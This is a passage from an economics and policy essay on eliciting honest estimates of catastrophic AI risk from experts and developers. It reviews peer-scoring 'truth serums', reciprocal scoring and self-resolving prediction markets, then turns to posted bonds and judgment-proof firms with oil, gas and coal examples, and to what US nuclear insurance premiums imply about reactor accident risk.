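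Finding enough independent experts may be hard, though. Many people with detailed knowledge of frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or hope to. Experts with no financial interest may still care about the fee. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might answer yes whatever they thought about this particular disaster, because a high fee would slow training. Goel and colleagues cover only respondents who all want the same false answer, and leave opposing interests for later work.

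The last defence is to fine developers heavily for collusion and reward whistleblowers. If collusion saves each of five developers $20 million and the agency catches one such agreement in ten, the fine must exceed $200 million per company to deter them. But developers already publish safety reports and discuss risk publicly, so they could settle on a common view without a secret meeting. An agency would struggle to prove that five similar answers came from an agreement rather than from reading the same research.

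Trout would also bar respondents from polling other experts just before the survey. The truth serum depends on experts using their own opinions to predict the answers, and a recent poll would give them a better guide. If everyone predicted 30% because of a poll and 30% then answered yes, both answers would score zero, so honesty would earn nothing extra. The ban wouldn't cover polls by outsiders, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI risk. The agency's own survey from the previous year would be an even better guide, and the fee would reveal its result even if the agency kept the answers secret.

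### Coordinated lies and hidden knowledge

Honesty is never the only equilibrium. If every expert in the example reversed both their answers and their predictions, they would all earn exactly what they earned by being honest. Experts are unlikely to do this by accident, but a formula that only compares answers cannot distinguish the two cases.

A lie that benefits everyone is a more realistic danger. In the web service example, customers can all complain, whatever the speed, and collect the full refund. Goel and colleagues prove that this remains an equilibrium, and that the company can't make honesty more profitable without paying out more in total than the full refunds. Their example of respondents with a financial stake in the result is LIBOR, an interest rate that banks used to set by reporting their own borrowing costs. The universal lie stops being an equilibrium if some customers are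 known to be honest, even if nobody knows which ones, but the payments must then be larger. Trout's independent experts could be these honest respondents, so including a majority of them is probably the most useful of the defences.

Peer scoring also gives a developer little reason to reveal what only it knows. Suppose a secret test convinces a developer that the answer is yes. The developer learns nothing from the test about how the other 199 experts will answer. If it expects 20% of them to answer yes and the average prediction to be 20% too, it expects a score of zero for either answer. Even a tiny saving on the fee would then lead it to answer no. This undermines Trout's main reason for including developers, which was to use their private information.

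Experts also go unpunished for shared mistakes. If most of them rely on the same flawed study, those who repeat its conclusion can earn as much as if that conclusion were correct.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler kind of peer scoring. The organiser divides forecasters with good track records into two teams, and each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, they should do the same. They can report probabilities directly, without anyone needing to understand logarithms.

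But if forecasters expect the other team to be lazy, they should be lazy too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating pandemic deaths over the next century. If all three say zero, all repeat a figure from a quick search, or all report the result of serious modelling, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too. The method therefore depends on forecasters who are good and know that the others are good, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out.

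For the main experiment, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave impossible forecasts. The participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes each won $100. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, winners were chosen at random.

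| Group | People | Median error | Median error, including ranges | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

*(Errors are in standard deviations from the third group's mean, so lower is better.)*

Both groups with accuracy prizes did clearly better than the group without them. On single best guesses, forecasters scored on matching superforecasters did not differ significantly from those scored on matching outcomes. When forecasters also had to give ranges, those scored on outcomes did slightly better.

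These results are encouraging, but the experiment avoided the hardest part of the problem. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting superforecasters' answers, not one another's. They may have considered the superforecasters much better informed than themselves, and the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes. An AI agency would have no such panel for the probability of extinction. No one in the experiment gained from a low forecast of the oil price, either.

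A second study used the method on questions whose answers nobody could ever check. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Covid deaths each of eleven US policies, and two combinations of policies, would prevent. The teams worked independently but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Together, their forecasts suggested that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save over 40,000 lives in 2020.

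Agreement between teams is weaker evidence than it seems. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters could agree because they had all copied the conclusions of the same leading paper. The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which can be checked. Their median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but the United States reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the 2021 figure would have lost money for being so far from the other team's prediction.

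Nineteen of the forecasters later completed an anonymous survey, and seven of them admitted that they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, by about 15% on average. They had no outside reason to favour any particular answer, so they misreported because of the scoring itself or personal habits.

Karger and colleagues accept that a forecaster should ignore information the other team doesn't have. To address this, they propose using large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. That works for articles but not for a developer's internal test results, because if each outsider has a 0.01% chance of learning about a secret test, a team of 50 has a 99.5% chance of missing it.

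Karger and colleagues later recommended measures of this kind for existential risk as a supplement to accuracy scores on questions whose answers become known, which is a more modest use than setting a fee.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Another design tries to make the last forecaster a substitute for the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one of their own. After every forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 5%, so nobody knows who will be last. Most forecasters then earn

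f ln(q/o) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − o)),

where o is the forecast they found, q is their own forecast and f is the final one. The last few receive a flat fee.

For example, suppose a unit of score is worth $1 million and a forecaster raises the previous forecast from 2% to 5%. If the final forecast is 4%, she earns $6,800 for moving the forecast in the right direction. If the final forecast is 2%, she loses about $12,100. People who only repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, so a group gains nothing by coordinating on an uninformative answer.

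The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so they should know the most. Someone who forecasts much earlier can't mislead the last forecaster much, because many others add information in between. Those who forecast too close to the end could, so they receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, care only about average pay, start from the same beliefs and have separate information, so that their errors are independent given the truth. AI experts who read the same papers and work with the same models would violate the last condition. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to obtain, and that relying on them could be catastrophic.

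A developer could exploit the flat fee. Suppose that lowering the final forecast from 5% to 1% saves it $1 billion, and that there is a 5% chance the market closes immediately after its forecast. Lowering the figure is then worth $50 million on average, even if later forecasters would always correct it. If they did, the developer would lose about 0.04 of a unit of score, so each unit would have to be worth more than $1 billion to deter this lie.

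Tests of simpler self-resolving markets have had mixed results. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people used play money to estimate the share of black balls in an urn. A market that closed at random and paid out the closing price was as accurate as one that paid according to the real share. But participants may not have noticed the difference between the two payout rules, since so few passed the comprehension check. In a smaller study of 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones, and their forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance.

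### Evidence from other tests

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty without knowing the truth, and concluded that nobody should recommend them for practical use yet. Few studies have tested them, and the results are mostly weak, mainly because the formulas are so complicated that respondents rarely understand them. An incentive people don't understand can't affect what they say.

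Trout cites a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec as evidence for the truth serum, but calls for more tests. Weaver and Prelec showed people a list of names and terms, some of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. People claimed to recognise fewer invented names when the truth serum determined their pay, even if they also received a small payment for every name they claimed to know. Of the study's experiments, the one with this added payment came closest to a developer's position.

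In most of these experiments, however, the researchers told people that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it works quite reliably, whether or not the researchers actually use a formula. For example, people who had to donate their own earnings gave away 44%, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. When people answering the hypothetical question were also told that honesty would pay, they said 47%. In a separate study, the method worked only on women and inexperienced respondents. It would be less likely to work on an AI company, which could hire economists to check whether the claim was true. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments omitted the claim and only showed participants their scores. The participants' answers still became more accurate over time, which is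 better evidence for the formula itself.

Other tests give more reason for caution. In 2014, Gao and colleagues had people play a simple peer-scoring game many times. The players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and were less honest than people who received a flat payment. A study that used the truth serum for long-term energy prices produced scores that made no sense. Experts would have earned a high score for forecasting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, but would have lost points for forecasting a rise in between. An agency that asked experts to choose between bands of risk could likewise reward answers of 0.1% or 10% and penalise an answer of 1%.

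The most relevant evidence on rare events is a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann also reviews. It tested proxy scoring, in which a forecaster's score depends on how close their forecast is to a combination of other people's forecasts. Proxy scoring made forecasts of low-probability events significantly more accurate than simply asking for them did, and about as accurate as scoring them against outcomes with the quadratic rule. The study suggests that peer scoring can get people to work harder on estimating small probabilities, although its forecasters had no reason to prefer a low figure.

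*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies the method to AI systems that make forecasts. It scores each system by comparing its forecast with an average of the others' forecasts, pushed further from 50%, and finds that these scores correlate strongly with scores based on actual outcomes. This could help an agency choose evaluators like those in Abaluck's proposal before the outcomes of many of their forecasts were known. The correlation is not evidence that peer scoring makes anyone honest, and Lehmann dismisses similar comparisons using human forecasts as evidence of this because the forecasters already had a reason to tell the truth.

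The most promising test involved peer betting, in which people bet on how many others will give a certain answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained the payments in full and never suggested that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to identify the right one of two boxes, and could do extra unpaid tasks to get more clues. Lehmann reports that people who bet on their peers did more of these tasks than people paid a flat amount, but fewer than people who bet on the actual answer. In a second study, peer betting increased the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%. Baillon and colleagues also show in theory that large enough rewards can overcome a reason to lie, but that people with such a reason put less effort into finding the truth. In another experiment, a closely related method had no effect on honesty.

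Lehmann argues that truth serums should be compared with simply asking people, which usually works fairly well. An agency could therefore start by paying independent experts a flat fee for their estimates. Leaving developers out would lose little of their private knowledge, since peer scoring gives them little reason to share it. Before adding a truth serum, the agency could test it on people who stood to gain from a particular answer. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments that gain was a small bonus, while a developer in the example above would save $5 million on every training run.

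## Posted bonds and the limits of what a firm can pay

Fees, fines and liability influence a developer only up to the amount it can lose. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and the first $50 billion would bankrupt the developer, the other $950 billion has no effect on its decisions. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. One remedy is a posted bond, money that a firm hands over before it acts and gets back only if stated conditions hold. Oil, gas and coal companies have worked under bonding rules for decades, with mixed results.

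### Care that stops at the firm's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how limited assets weaken liability. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. If a firm must pay for any harm it causes, it therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × A,

where p(x) is the probability of an accident and A is the most the firm can lose. Society would want it to minimise x + p(x) × D, where D is the full harm.

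Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A developer that spends nothing on prevention has a 2% chance of causing one each year, and every $100 million of yearly spending halves that chance.

| Most the developer can lose | Yearly spending on prevention | Remaining risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $711 million | 0.014% |
| $400 billion | $579 million | 0.036% |
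| $200 billion | $479 million | 0.072% |
| $50 billion | $279 million | 0.29% |
| $10 billion | $47 million | 1.4% |
| $5 billion | Nothing | 2% |

Each time the amount at stake halves, the remaining risk doubles. Below about $7 billion, the developer spends nothing at all.

A large AI developer might be worth far more to its owners than its victims could collect from it. Suppose investors value it at $400 billion, mostly for the profits they expect, but its cash and equipment would provide only $50 billion to compensate victims after a disaster. The prospect of losing the full $400 billion would determine how careful the owners are.

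Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing. If courts expected $711 million of prevention, any developer with more than about $368 billion at stake would spend that much to escape liability, including the one worth $400 billion. But courts would have to know the right amount, which is difficult for new AI dangers.

Limited assets also affect whether a firm starts a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, an electricity company builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose. The $400 billion developer in the table imposes an expected $361 million of harm a year but counts only $144 million of it, so it would go ahead with a model that earned $200 million a year after safety costs.

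### Subsidiaries, creditors and bailouts

The amount at stake can be much smaller than a company's value. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but not their other wealth. A company can get the same protection by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary. If the subsidiary holds $10 billion and the parent would lose nothing more, spending on prevention in the example falls to $47 million a year and the risk rises to 1.4%. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's liabilities (called piercing the corporate veil). Shavell lists this as a possible remedy, but notes that it reduces risk only if the parent has assets of its own and can control what the subsidiary does.

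In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets usually collect before accident victims do. If the developer had borrowed $30 billion against its computer chips, victims could collect only $20 billion of the $50 billion. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), says there often isn't much money left by the time a bankruptcy gets to environmental costs.

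Owners who expect a bailout have less to lose. If the $400 billion developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would rescue it and spare its shareholders any loss, its expected loss falls to $200 billion. In the example, that doubles the remaining risk and puts the expected loss below the $368 billion at which a negligence rule would make the developer fully careful.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others.

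### What a bond adds

A bond doesn't increase the amount a developer's owners can lose. Suppose the $400 billion developer posts $10 billion of its own cash and forfeits it only if it causes a catastrophe. Its owners still have $400 billion to lose, so they have no new reason to be careful. The victims are better off, though, because the developer can't spend the $10 billion, pledge it to lenders or move it to another company.

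To make a developer more careful, a bond has to put extra money at risk or penalise something short of a disaster. In the subsidiary example, a regulator could make the parent post $40 billion before the subsidiary releases the model. That would raise the amount at stake from $10 billion to $50 billion and cut the risk from 1.4% to 0.29%.

A developer's willingness to post a bond also says something about its beliefs. Let v be the yearly profit from releasing a model, B the bond, q the developer's probability of forfeiting it, and k the return it gives up by leaving the money with a custodian. It will post the bond only if

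v > (k + q)B.

Suppose the release is worth $1 billion, the bond is $10 billion, and the developer could earn 12% on money that earns 4% in custody, so k is 8%. The developer will go ahead only if it thinks the chance of forfeiture, q, is below 2%. If the release is worth $5 billion, it will go ahead if it thinks q is below 42%. So when a developer goes ahead, the regulator learns an upper limit on q only if it knows how much the release is worth.

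The bond's terms matter as much as its size.

| Term | Example for a new model | What a bad choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10 billion | If it is too low, forfeiting costs less than taking care |
| Holder | An independent custodian | The developer or its creditors may get the money first |
| Forfeiture condition | An outside investigator confirms a theft of the model's weights | The parties spend years in court |
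| Release date | Half after one year, the rest after two | The money goes back before the harm appears, or never goes back |

Choosing when to return the bond is especially difficult if a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then keep a copy, so the danger doesn't end when the developer stops offering the model.

### A bond that shrinks as doubt does

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) sets out a bond for activities whose dangers nobody can yet measure. A firm would pay directly for the damage it was known to cause. It would also post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest future damage it might cause. The bond would earn interest in escrow, and the firm would get it back with part of the interest if it could prove that the damage had not happened and would not happen. If damage occurred,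 the bond would pay for repairs and compensation.

The size of the bond depends on the worst case, not its probability, so a firm can't reduce it by calling a disaster unlikely. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) argue in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* that bonds set this way suit problems with unknown probabilities. The firm would get part of its money back whenever new evidence ruled out some of the possible damage. A court-like body would settle disputes, with the burden of proof on the firm.

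This gives a developer a reason to investigate. Suppose it has posted $20 billion and a year of tests could show that the damage would be at most $5 billion. At a k of 8%, getting $15 billion back would save it $1.2 billion a year, so it could afford a lot of testing. If it instead faced a penalty for understating risk, it might avoid tests that could produce incriminating documents. Perrings adds in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that when an activity has no precedent, research done in advance is the only source of information about its effects. But the bond rewards reassuring results more than accurate ones, so someone other than the developer would have to check the tests.

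Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested bonds with a computer game in which people managed a polluting firm for 60 simulated years. Players chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. They paid for damage after it happened until a random point between years 20 and 40, when the game switched to a bond. In preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But they always had at least 20 simulated years of practice before the bond began, which might explain some of the improvement.

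The largest plausible damage from advanced AI is human extinction, and nobody could post a bond to cover it. A flexible bond for AI would have to cover a smaller disaster, such as an attack that did $20 billion of damage.

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) identify three limits in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*: moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions. They took these objections from research on employers who make workers post bonds against shirking. Costanza and Cornwell had expected locked-up money to cost firms very little on average, because it would earn interest. That seems optimistic for a fast-growing AI company with better uses for its cash. At a k of 8%, a $20 billion bond costs $1.6 billion a year even if nothing goes wrong. A developer could instead pay a surety company to guarantee the bond, for a fee that Costanza and Cornwell put at 1% to 5% of the amount.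 But a surety might refuse to guarantee so much for a risk it couldn't estimate.

Moral hazard can affect both parties. An employer who holds a worker's bond can gain by falsely accusing the worker of shirking, and a regulator that keeps forfeited bonds would have a similar temptation. Paying the money to victims or an unrelated fund would remove that temptation. Shogren and colleagues' main example is farm pollution, because the damage is hard to trace to one farm. An AI developer could likewise argue that an attacker had used several companies' models and that a rival should forfeit its bond instead.

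### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state has to pay for the work. Texas requires operators to guarantee the work with cash, a bond or a letter of credit, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. Before a law passed in 2001, many operators could pay a small fee instead. The bond was $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

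*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the 2001 law to measure how much bankruptcy had been protecting careless firms. The law applied to operators from their next yearly licence renewal, so similar firms became subject to it in different months. About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, and they tended to be small firms with poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of those that stayed, oil production fell by about 4%. Small firms' environmental outcomes, including abandoned wells and water pollution, improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, and it may have been doing more harm than good.

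These are large effects for bonds so small that an operator with 99 wells had to guarantee only about $505 per well. The effects were probably this large because most operators bought their guarantee from a private company, called a surety, which had its own money at risk. According to the American Economic Association, sureties set premiums based on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A driller with a bad record therefore had to pay more, however safe it believed it was. Sureties could judge drillers by thousands of past wells, but they would have no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

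The Texas bonds did not cover the full cost of plugging wells, and most bonds elsewhere don't either. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states it studied. On federal land, the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well, while reclaiming a well cost about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). An operator could save almost $69,000 per well by walking away, so it had a reason to do so unless it cared about its reputation or wanted to drill again.

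Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year during the pandemic and left many wells behind. TIPRO (2023), an industry association, replies that Texas never meant bonds to pay for everything, and that they are one of more than 20 sources of money for the state's clean-up fund. Both points are consistent with Boomhower's results, since a bond can drive out the worst operators and still leave the public with most of the bill when a whole industry gets into trouble.

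### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A 1977 federal law requires US coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine. The law lets states accept a company's own promise to pay, known as a self-bond, if the company passes tests of financial strength. The company sets aside no money and no third party backs the promise, so a self-bond is cheap for a healthy company but worth very little if the company fails.

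Coal prices then fell, and three of the largest producers filed for bankruptcy within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Peabody alone had more than $1 billion of self-bonds. Wyoming had accepted about $411 million in self-bonds from Alpha and $486 million from Arch. During the bankruptcies it settled for priority claims of up to $61 million and $75 million, or about 15% of each amount. Wyoming did not have to restore the mines itself, because they kept operating and guarantees from other companies later replaced the self-bonds. But if the mines had closed in 2016, the state would have had to find most of the money to restore them elsewhere.

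The financial tests failed because they were based on each company's recent accounts, while the danger was a collapse in the coal market. An AI developer's promise to pay would be weaker still, because the disaster it covered could bankrupt the developer. A bond made up of the developer's own shares would have the same problem.

Cash bonds can also fail if they are too small. Costanza and Cornwell report that some mining companies found it cheaper to forfeit their bonds than to restore the land. But Boyd reviewed US rules on financial guarantees for environmental damage and concluded that, on the whole, they improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery.

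### Bonds in a race to deploy AI

For AI, the most developed version of the idea is in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Let V be its value, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of the investment, S the loser's share of the value, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival. The first to deploy expects

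(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects

SπV − (1 − π)D.

A catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally, so the D term is the same in both lines and cancels when a rival compares going first with going second. Each rival therefore prefers to go first once V exceeds I/[π(1 − 2S)], however large D is.

A liability L that falls only on the first to deploy doesn't cancel. It raises the threshold to

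V = [I + (1 − π)L] / [π(1 − 2S)].

The next table covers a case in which the investment costs $20 billion, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion.

| Liability of the first to deploy | Value at which a rival deploys |
|---|---|
| None | $22 billion |
| $50 billion | $28 billion |
| $500 billion | $78 billion |
| $2 trillion | $244 billion |

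At $244 billion, the benefit of deployment just covers the investment and the expected harm to both rivals. Reaching that threshold requires a liability of 2D, which Tan accepts is more than any company or government could post. A smaller liability still makes premature deployment less attractive, and Tan thinks it would be most useful for disasters that people survive.

Tan proposes that developers post the money before deployment, either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond sold to investors. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, even if no harm followed. However, in the formula the developer loses L only with probability 1 − π, as though it forfeited the money only if the AI turned out to be unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, the threshold would be [I + L]/[π(1 − 2S)], and $200 billion would have the same effect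 as $2 trillion has in the table.

That makes the bond cheaper, but it then enforces the certifier's judgement without showing the regulator what the developer believes. A developer that is certain to forfeit $200 billion for skipping certification expects to lose the same amount whether it thinks the AI is 90% or 99% likely to be safe. Tan also warns that a developer might willingly forfeit the money if winning the race would bring it lasting dominance, and suggests reducing that temptation by making the winner share its gains.

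### What should forfeit the bond

A bond that a developer forfeits only if humanity dies out would reveal nothing about its beliefs, for the same reason as a prepaid bet on extinction. If p is the developer's probability of extinction, it expects to gain

(1 − p)(v − kB).

This is positive whenever v is greater than kB, so p doesn't affect the decision.

If a theft of the model's weights forfeits the bond instead, the developer expects to gain v − (k + q)B, where q is the probability it assigns to a theft. Its decision now depends partly on that estimate. If the profit v is $1 billion, the bond B is $10 billion and k is 8%, it will go ahead only if it puts q below 2%. The bond still doesn't test the developer's view of what a thief might do with the weights.

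To get an actual probability, a regulator could combine the bond with the earlier schedule of fees and liability, under which a developer that declares a risk of r pays a fee of cr and owes −c ln r if the event happens. Posting that liability in advance would guarantee payment. But a low declaration would then require a large bond, which is expensive to hold, and the developer's cheapest declaration would be

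r = p + k,

where p is now its probability of the event. At a k of 8%, a developer that believed the risk was 1% would declare 9%. If the custodian paid the developer's full cost of capital, k would be zero and honesty would be cheapest again. The regulator could also subtract k from each declaration, but it would need to know k for every developer.

The developer would have a reason to hide a theft, as it would with scored forecasts of theft, because reporting it would mean losing the $10 billion bond. To reduce that incentive, the regulator could take only $2 billion if the developer reported the theft promptly and the full $10 billion if it didn't. Reporting would then cost less on average than hiding the theft, as long as the chance of discovery was above 20%. But a developer that intended to report would have only $2 billion at stake, and so less reason to prevent the theft.

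A developer could also forfeit a bond for dishonest reporting, if investigators proved that it had hidden evidence or given the regulator a lower risk figure than it used internally. Like a fine for understating risk, this could work for extinction forecasts too. Unlike a fine, the bond is paid in advance, so the developer can't spend the money or go bankrupt first. But proving a lie requires evidence of what the company believed, so a developer could protect itself by never writing down an internal figure. The regulator could therefore also require the developer to run and record a set of agreed tests to get its bond back.

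### Small firms and competition

A large bond is hardest on small companies. If a $10 billion bond earns 4% interest in escrow, an established developer that could earn 12% elsewhere gives up $800 million a year. A start-up whose investors expect 30% would give up $2.6 billion a year, if it could raise the money at all.

Costanza and Cornwell welcome this effect, because the public shouldn't have to pay for damage that a company can't cover. They suggest that small firms could post a bond jointly or switch to safer technology that needs only a small one. Shavell's objection to minimum-asset rules also applies here. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage but have expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay for the expected harm and who might have been reasonably careful anyway. *Minimum asset requirements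 and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) repeats the warning but also finds that such rules can make the remaining firms more careful.

In Texas, larger firms had better environmental records, so moving production to them reduced pollution. A similar shift may not reduce risk in AI, where the largest companies train the most capable models. An AI regulator could set the bond according to what a model can do, so a small company with a harmless model would post little or nothing. But if bonds still left only two or three frontier developers, the government might depend on them too much to let any fail, and owners who expected a bailout would again have less reason to be careful.

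Concern for small firms can also weaken a bonding rule after it has passed. Supporters of a 2003 Texas bill to repeal parts of the 2001 law argued that it would protect small oil businesses, according to the House Research Organization. A federal proposal described by Taxpayers for Common Sense in July 2026 would cut the minimum bond for a single oil and gas lease to $10,000, the amount set in 1960.

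## What nuclear insurance premiums revealed about reactor risk

Sureties in Texas charged careless drillers more because the sureties' own money was at risk. Insurers of US nuclear power plants also have their own money at risk, and the danger they cover resembles AI risk more closely than drilling does. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that there are almost no statistics on them, and one could cost far more than the operator owns. The insurers' premiums might therefore give a regulator an estimate of the risk that doesn't come from the operator, and economists have been trying to derive one since the 1980s.

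### The Price-Anderson system

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant owners to insure against harm to the public and limits what they can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, which provides another $15 billion. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If claims were larger still, each owner could owe a further 5%, bringing the total to just over $16 billion. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress would decide whether to provide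 more.

*The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, explains that the maker of a faulty part can be liable for a nuclear accident, although people often describe the operator as exclusively liable. But the operator's policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident, apart from the federal government, so the same insurer pays no matter who was at fault. Other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a single premium covers most of what private insurers could have to pay the public for an accident at a given plant.

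The private layer has been enough to cover claims so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the cover then available. The Fukushima accident of 2011 did more than $200 billion of damage, counted broadly, which is about twelve times what the whole US system could pay today.

### From a premium to a probability

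An insurer that expects to stay in business charges at least what it expects to pay out. On top of that it adds its expenses and a risk load, which is the charge for uncertainty, capital and profit. Suppose a policy pays either its full limit, L, or nothing. If the insurer puts the probability of a claim at q, the premium is

P = qL + expenses + risk load,

so q can be at most P/L. In 2025 the average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover. On this reasoning, the insurers thought the chance of an accident that would use up the whole policy was no higher than 0.22% a year, or one in about 450 years.

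That limit applies only to accidents large enough to exhaust the policy. If the average claim were $50 million, the same premium would be consistent with a 2.2% chance of a claim each year.

The true annual probability of an accident that exhausts a site's policy is probably far below 0.22%. In 2019 the premium was $987,000 for $450 million of cover, which also works out to 0.22%, and there were 58 operating sites. If each site had a 0.22% chance per year, such an accident would happen about every eight years on average. None has happened in the US in more than six decades.

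Much of the gap comes from how the insurers handle premiums. They put about 75% of each premium into a reserve for claims and return what is left after ten years. They refunded 70% of the premiums paid in 2008. The table applies the same proportions to a premium of $1.1 million, with interest at 4%.

| Part of the premium treated as the charge for risk | Value when paid | Implied yearly chance of a full claim |
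|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1.1 million | 0.22% |
| What is left after the refund | $580,000 | 0.12% |
| The same, without expenses, taxes, commissions and basic profit | $305,000 | 0.06% |
| Only the part of the reserve that the insurers did not return | $55,000 | 0.01% |

The last two rows differ because the insurers keep the interest on the reserve. An outsider could defend any of the four figures, and they span a factor of 20.

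The reserve also shifts some of the loss from insurers to operators. Operators paid about $640 million into it between 2009 and 2017, more than the $450 million limit on a single site's policy. Even after some spending on claims, refunds due to the operators could have covered much of the cost of one large accident, so the insurers had less than the full policy limit at stake.

Even the money for claims covers more than accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues count 243 incidents, most of them involving workers' exposure or routine releases, and report that ten class actions account for 78% of the expense of responding to the incidents.

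All of these corrections lower the estimate, so a premium is much better evidence against a high risk figure than against a low one. If a campaigner said that a plant with a yearly premium of $1.1 million had a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million accident, a regulator could reply that its insurers would then expect to lose about $9 million a year. If the operator said the chance was 0.0001%, the premium would not contradict it, because almost all of it could be expenses and risk load.

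### What economists inferred

An early attempt appears in a footnote by Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*. The average premium was then about $800,000 for $160 million of cover. They allowed 60% for administration, and took from the insurers' own price schedule an expected loss of about $35 million if a serious release occurred. The implied probability was

0.4 × $0.8 million ÷ $35 million = 0.9% a year.

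This was at least thirty times the NRC's estimate for an average plant. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that the insurance was extremely expensive to run, or that insurers saw much more danger than the regulator did, or both. The premium alone isn't enough to tell which. The comparison is also loose, because the NRC figure they used elsewhere, 0.03%, was for a core meltdown, while the legal definition of a serious release included some accidents with only $5 million of damage outside the plant. Engineers disagreed too, with studies of individual plants putting the yearly chance of a meltdown anywhere from 0.0002% to 0.1%.

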